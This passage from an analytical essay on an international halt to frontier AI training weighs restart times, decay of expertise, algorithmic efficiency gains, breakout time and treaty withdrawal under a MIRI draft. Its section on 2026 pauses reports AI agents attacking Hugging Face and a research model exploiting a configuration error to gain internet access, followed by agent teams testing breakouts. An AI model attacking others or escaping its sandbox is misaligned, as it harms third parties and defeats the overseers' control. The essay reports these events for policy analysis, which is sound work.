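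A two-year halt would change very little for AI, because the chips would still be in their racks and most of the engineers would still work in the industry. After ten years many of them would have left, and after forty nobody who had trained a frontier model would remain. An AI agent kept from before the halt could replace some of that experience. If it cut the time needed to rebuild a skilled workforce from 36 months to 12, a restart after forty years would take 16 months instead of 40. The agent would make no difference in the bottom row, where the wait for chips determines the restart time.

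The MIRI draft puts countries in the third row because it keeps the fabs open. If other countries needed a year to notice a restart and respond, a seven-month restart would succeed in the early years of a halt. Even after ten years, they would have only four months to spare. The draft would therefore put inspectors in the data centres, where they might notice within days that a government had seized its chips. The other members would still have to respond effectively within about seven months. The draft lists sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centres. It relies on early warning and a willingness to act, and hardly at all on people losing their know-how.

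The formula probably underestimates the time needed, because some tasks depend on others. Engineers learn by working on real equipment, so they cannot finish their training before the equipment exists. The Fogbank team, for example, needed its new plant before it could learn to make the material at full scale. If each task had to wait for the one before, the worst case in the table would take 172 months instead of 124. However, a government could finish sooner by accepting a weaker model or a cruder weapon.

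### What happened when AI companies paused in 2026

AI companies have stopped training for weeks at a time, which gives a little evidence about very short halts. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early signs that a new model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the model's behaviour and its own safeguards in smaller runs.

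OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that agents instead practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, and has since resumed most of it.

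A company that keeps its chips, staff, code and weights can evidently restart within days of deciding to. OpenAI spent the weeks in between on security work, and nobody had to relearn anything. But in August it said that many of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that the work had caused great cost and delay.

These pauses provide almost no evidence about how tacit knowledge decays, because they were too short, the staff stayed, and smaller training runs continued during the August hold. They do show how much outsiders depended on OpenAI. The company decided when to stop and when it was safe to restart, and the public learned of both decisions from its announcements. Rival governments would want much more evidence than a company's word.

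### How cheaper training could undo a limit

Algorithmic progress speeds up a restart, even as decay slows it. The training compute needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen severalfold every year for more than a decade, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate. A limit on compute therefore allows more capable models as methods improve.

Suppose a model needs *C* operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it is *C*/*g*^*t*. It reaches a legal limit *L* when *g*^*t* = *C*/*L*, which gives

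*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*g*).

For a model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the draft's limit, the answer depends heavily on *g*, and estimates of *g* vary widely.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year for the fall in the compute requirement, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the requirement halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a statistical range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. The figures of 3 and 6 are therefore probably the middle and top of one study's range.

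Direct comparisons between individual models give higher numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions by a factor of between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. The highest estimate here comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the rate that would matter to a country restarting development. Despite its title, the paper forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year and treats anything from 2 to 200 as plausible. Some of the apparent gain may not be real, because developers have become better at preparing models for the tests used in these comparisons.

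| Factor per year | Source | Years until the run falls below 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it falls below 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 20 | Expectation of the MIRI Technical Governance Team's author | 2.1 | 3.6 |
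| 60 | The same post's title | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, training the model would come within the strict limit in less than six years. After about ten years, someone with 16 unregistered chips could train it in a week.

That model would be no more capable than the one that existed when the halt began. A country would pose a larger danger if it combined the new methods with its old chips. If methods became 3 times more efficient each year, and the country left the agreement after 5.7 years and repeated the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the resulting model would match one that would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train at the start of the halt, provided that the new methods worked equally well at that size.

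The coalition could lower its limits as methods improved. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts do this regularly, using broad tests to see when a model reaches an old level of performance with less compute. Similarly, the MIRI draft's technical body would test models from the monitored range. It could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the American and Chinese governments approved it.

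But lower limits are harder to enforce. To keep the same protection at a factor of 3 a year, the coalition would have to cut the allowance of unregistered chips from 16 to one within about two and a half years. After that, it would have to restrict ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues do not know whether anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. This is largely why they propose banning research.

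### Why progress might slow during a halt

All of these rates come from years of rapid growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth in AI companies' headcount of roughly 140 percent a year since ChatGPT. The draft treaty would stop the growth in compute and reverse much of the growth in headcount, so these rates are a poor forecast for a halt that also restricts research.

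Progress might slow even without the research ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both save a larger share of computation in larger training runs. If that is right, much of what looked like steady invention came from making training runs ever larger, and capping their size would end those gains. A small hidden cluster would also gain less than the averages suggest. The result is extrapolated from experiments, so it supports the prediction of a slowdown but doesn't measure one.

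Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may instead have come from better training data. This is less reassuring, because people could go on collecting good text and problems during a halt, and existing models could write more. The draft's controls include data selection and data generation, but an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a company was compiling a library of solved problems for its customers or for a future training run. Epoch AI also warns that changing some statistical assumptions can move an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

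If a well-enforced research ban reduced the yearly factor to 1.2, an invented figure, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 34 years to fall below the strict limit. A slow average would not rule out a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. One discovery of that size, made in secret or leaked publicly, could cancel many years of delay.

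The research ban is therefore meant to keep compute limits meaningful and to let the skill of frontier research fade. If the ban fails, restarting AI development gets faster over time, even as the people who could have done it at the start retire.

### Working backwards from breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to reach a forbidden result once it started trying. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited enrichment so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

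Some supporters of a pause want to set AI limits in the same way. They would decide how much warning the world needs, then cap capability far enough below the dangerous level to provide it. The cap could have to be well below that level, because AI models help to build their successors. With a higher cap, a violator would have less progress to make and a more capable model to help make it.

Suppose two stages remain on the path to a dangerous model. Each would take people 12 months without AI help, but the model available after the first stage halves the time needed for the second. A limit set before the first stage then gives 18 months of warning, while one set between the stages gives six. The proposed target is two to three years of warning, so that even a bad estimate would probably leave a year. Meeting that target might require destroying the most capable models that already exist.

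Scher and colleagues partly agree. Their MIRI draft would let chips keep running existing models because, when they wrote it, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. They add that once a model can do a large part of that research, controlling training is no longer enough, and inspectors would have to monitor what people use the model for. Agents have improved a good deal since then, so a halt that began now would need more intrusive inspection than the one they designed.

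Nobody can calculate the breakout time for AI. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but nobody can reliably predict which AI model will be dangerous or how much it will speed up work on its successor. A wide safety margin helps, but it also means countries must give up more to join the agreement.

Deleting the leading models might set the world back by only a few months or so at the industry's current pace, because open models, which nobody can recall, are roughly that far behind the best closed ones. A small hidden team with few chips could need far longer to catch up, so deletion is more effective when chip limits are tight. Reducing the number of chips that anyone may use together would also lengthen breakout time, and it is a safer basis for an agreement than deletion because inspectors can count chips.

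### Whether a halt should be easy to undo

Nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, so a country might refuse to give the technology up for good. Under the MIRI draft, it would keep its chips, models and fabs, and could resume development when the coalition lifted the limits. Scher and colleagues argue that countries should prepare for a long halt partly because they can always end it early. They also use access to chips as an incentive to join. Members could buy AI chips and run them under inspection, while there would be a presumption against sales to countries that stay outside.

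The same arrangements would make it easier to leave the treaty after an election or in a crisis. Each country would therefore have a reason to keep its own engineers ready. Schell thought this kind of readiness would deter cheating, while Schelling thought it would start a race.

The temptation would depend on what governments expect to gain. Scher argues that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would destroy its builder along with everyone else, so no one would gain by building it first. A government that believed this would need little policing. But many people in government and industry expect superintelligence to bring enormous wealth and military power, and even a government that shared Scher's view might doubt that its rivals did.

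A harsher treaty could close the fabs and destroy the existing chips. In the illustrative table, this would immediately raise the restart time to more than ten years, even if no knowledge had been lost. Scher and colleagues considered this option and decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips' benefits. It would also create a strategic risk, because if one country secretly kept a large cluster, rivals that had complied would need a decade to catch up.

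The draft treaty is designed to make withdrawal difficult without destroying anything. A country must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country that complied would be in much the same position as one with no chip industry. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, and Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

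The draft mentions some stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, or countries could place their most important data centres on the territory of a third party. These measures would take away the chips at the moment of withdrawal, so they would lengthen a restart even if skills hadn't faded. They would also give rivals power over hospitals, banks and anything else that had come to rely on AI. No existing lock is secure enough to resist a government that owns the chips, and the draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop one.

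Without such locks, inspection has to last as long as the halt does. In nuclear disarmament, inspectors gradually have less to do as buildings decay and specialists retire. This would help much less in a halt that kept the chips running and the weights on file. The inspectors would also need to recognise a forbidden training method decades after other people had stopped learning how such methods worked. The coalition would therefore have to keep some specialists of its own in practice, and they would be among the few people left who could quickly restart AI development.
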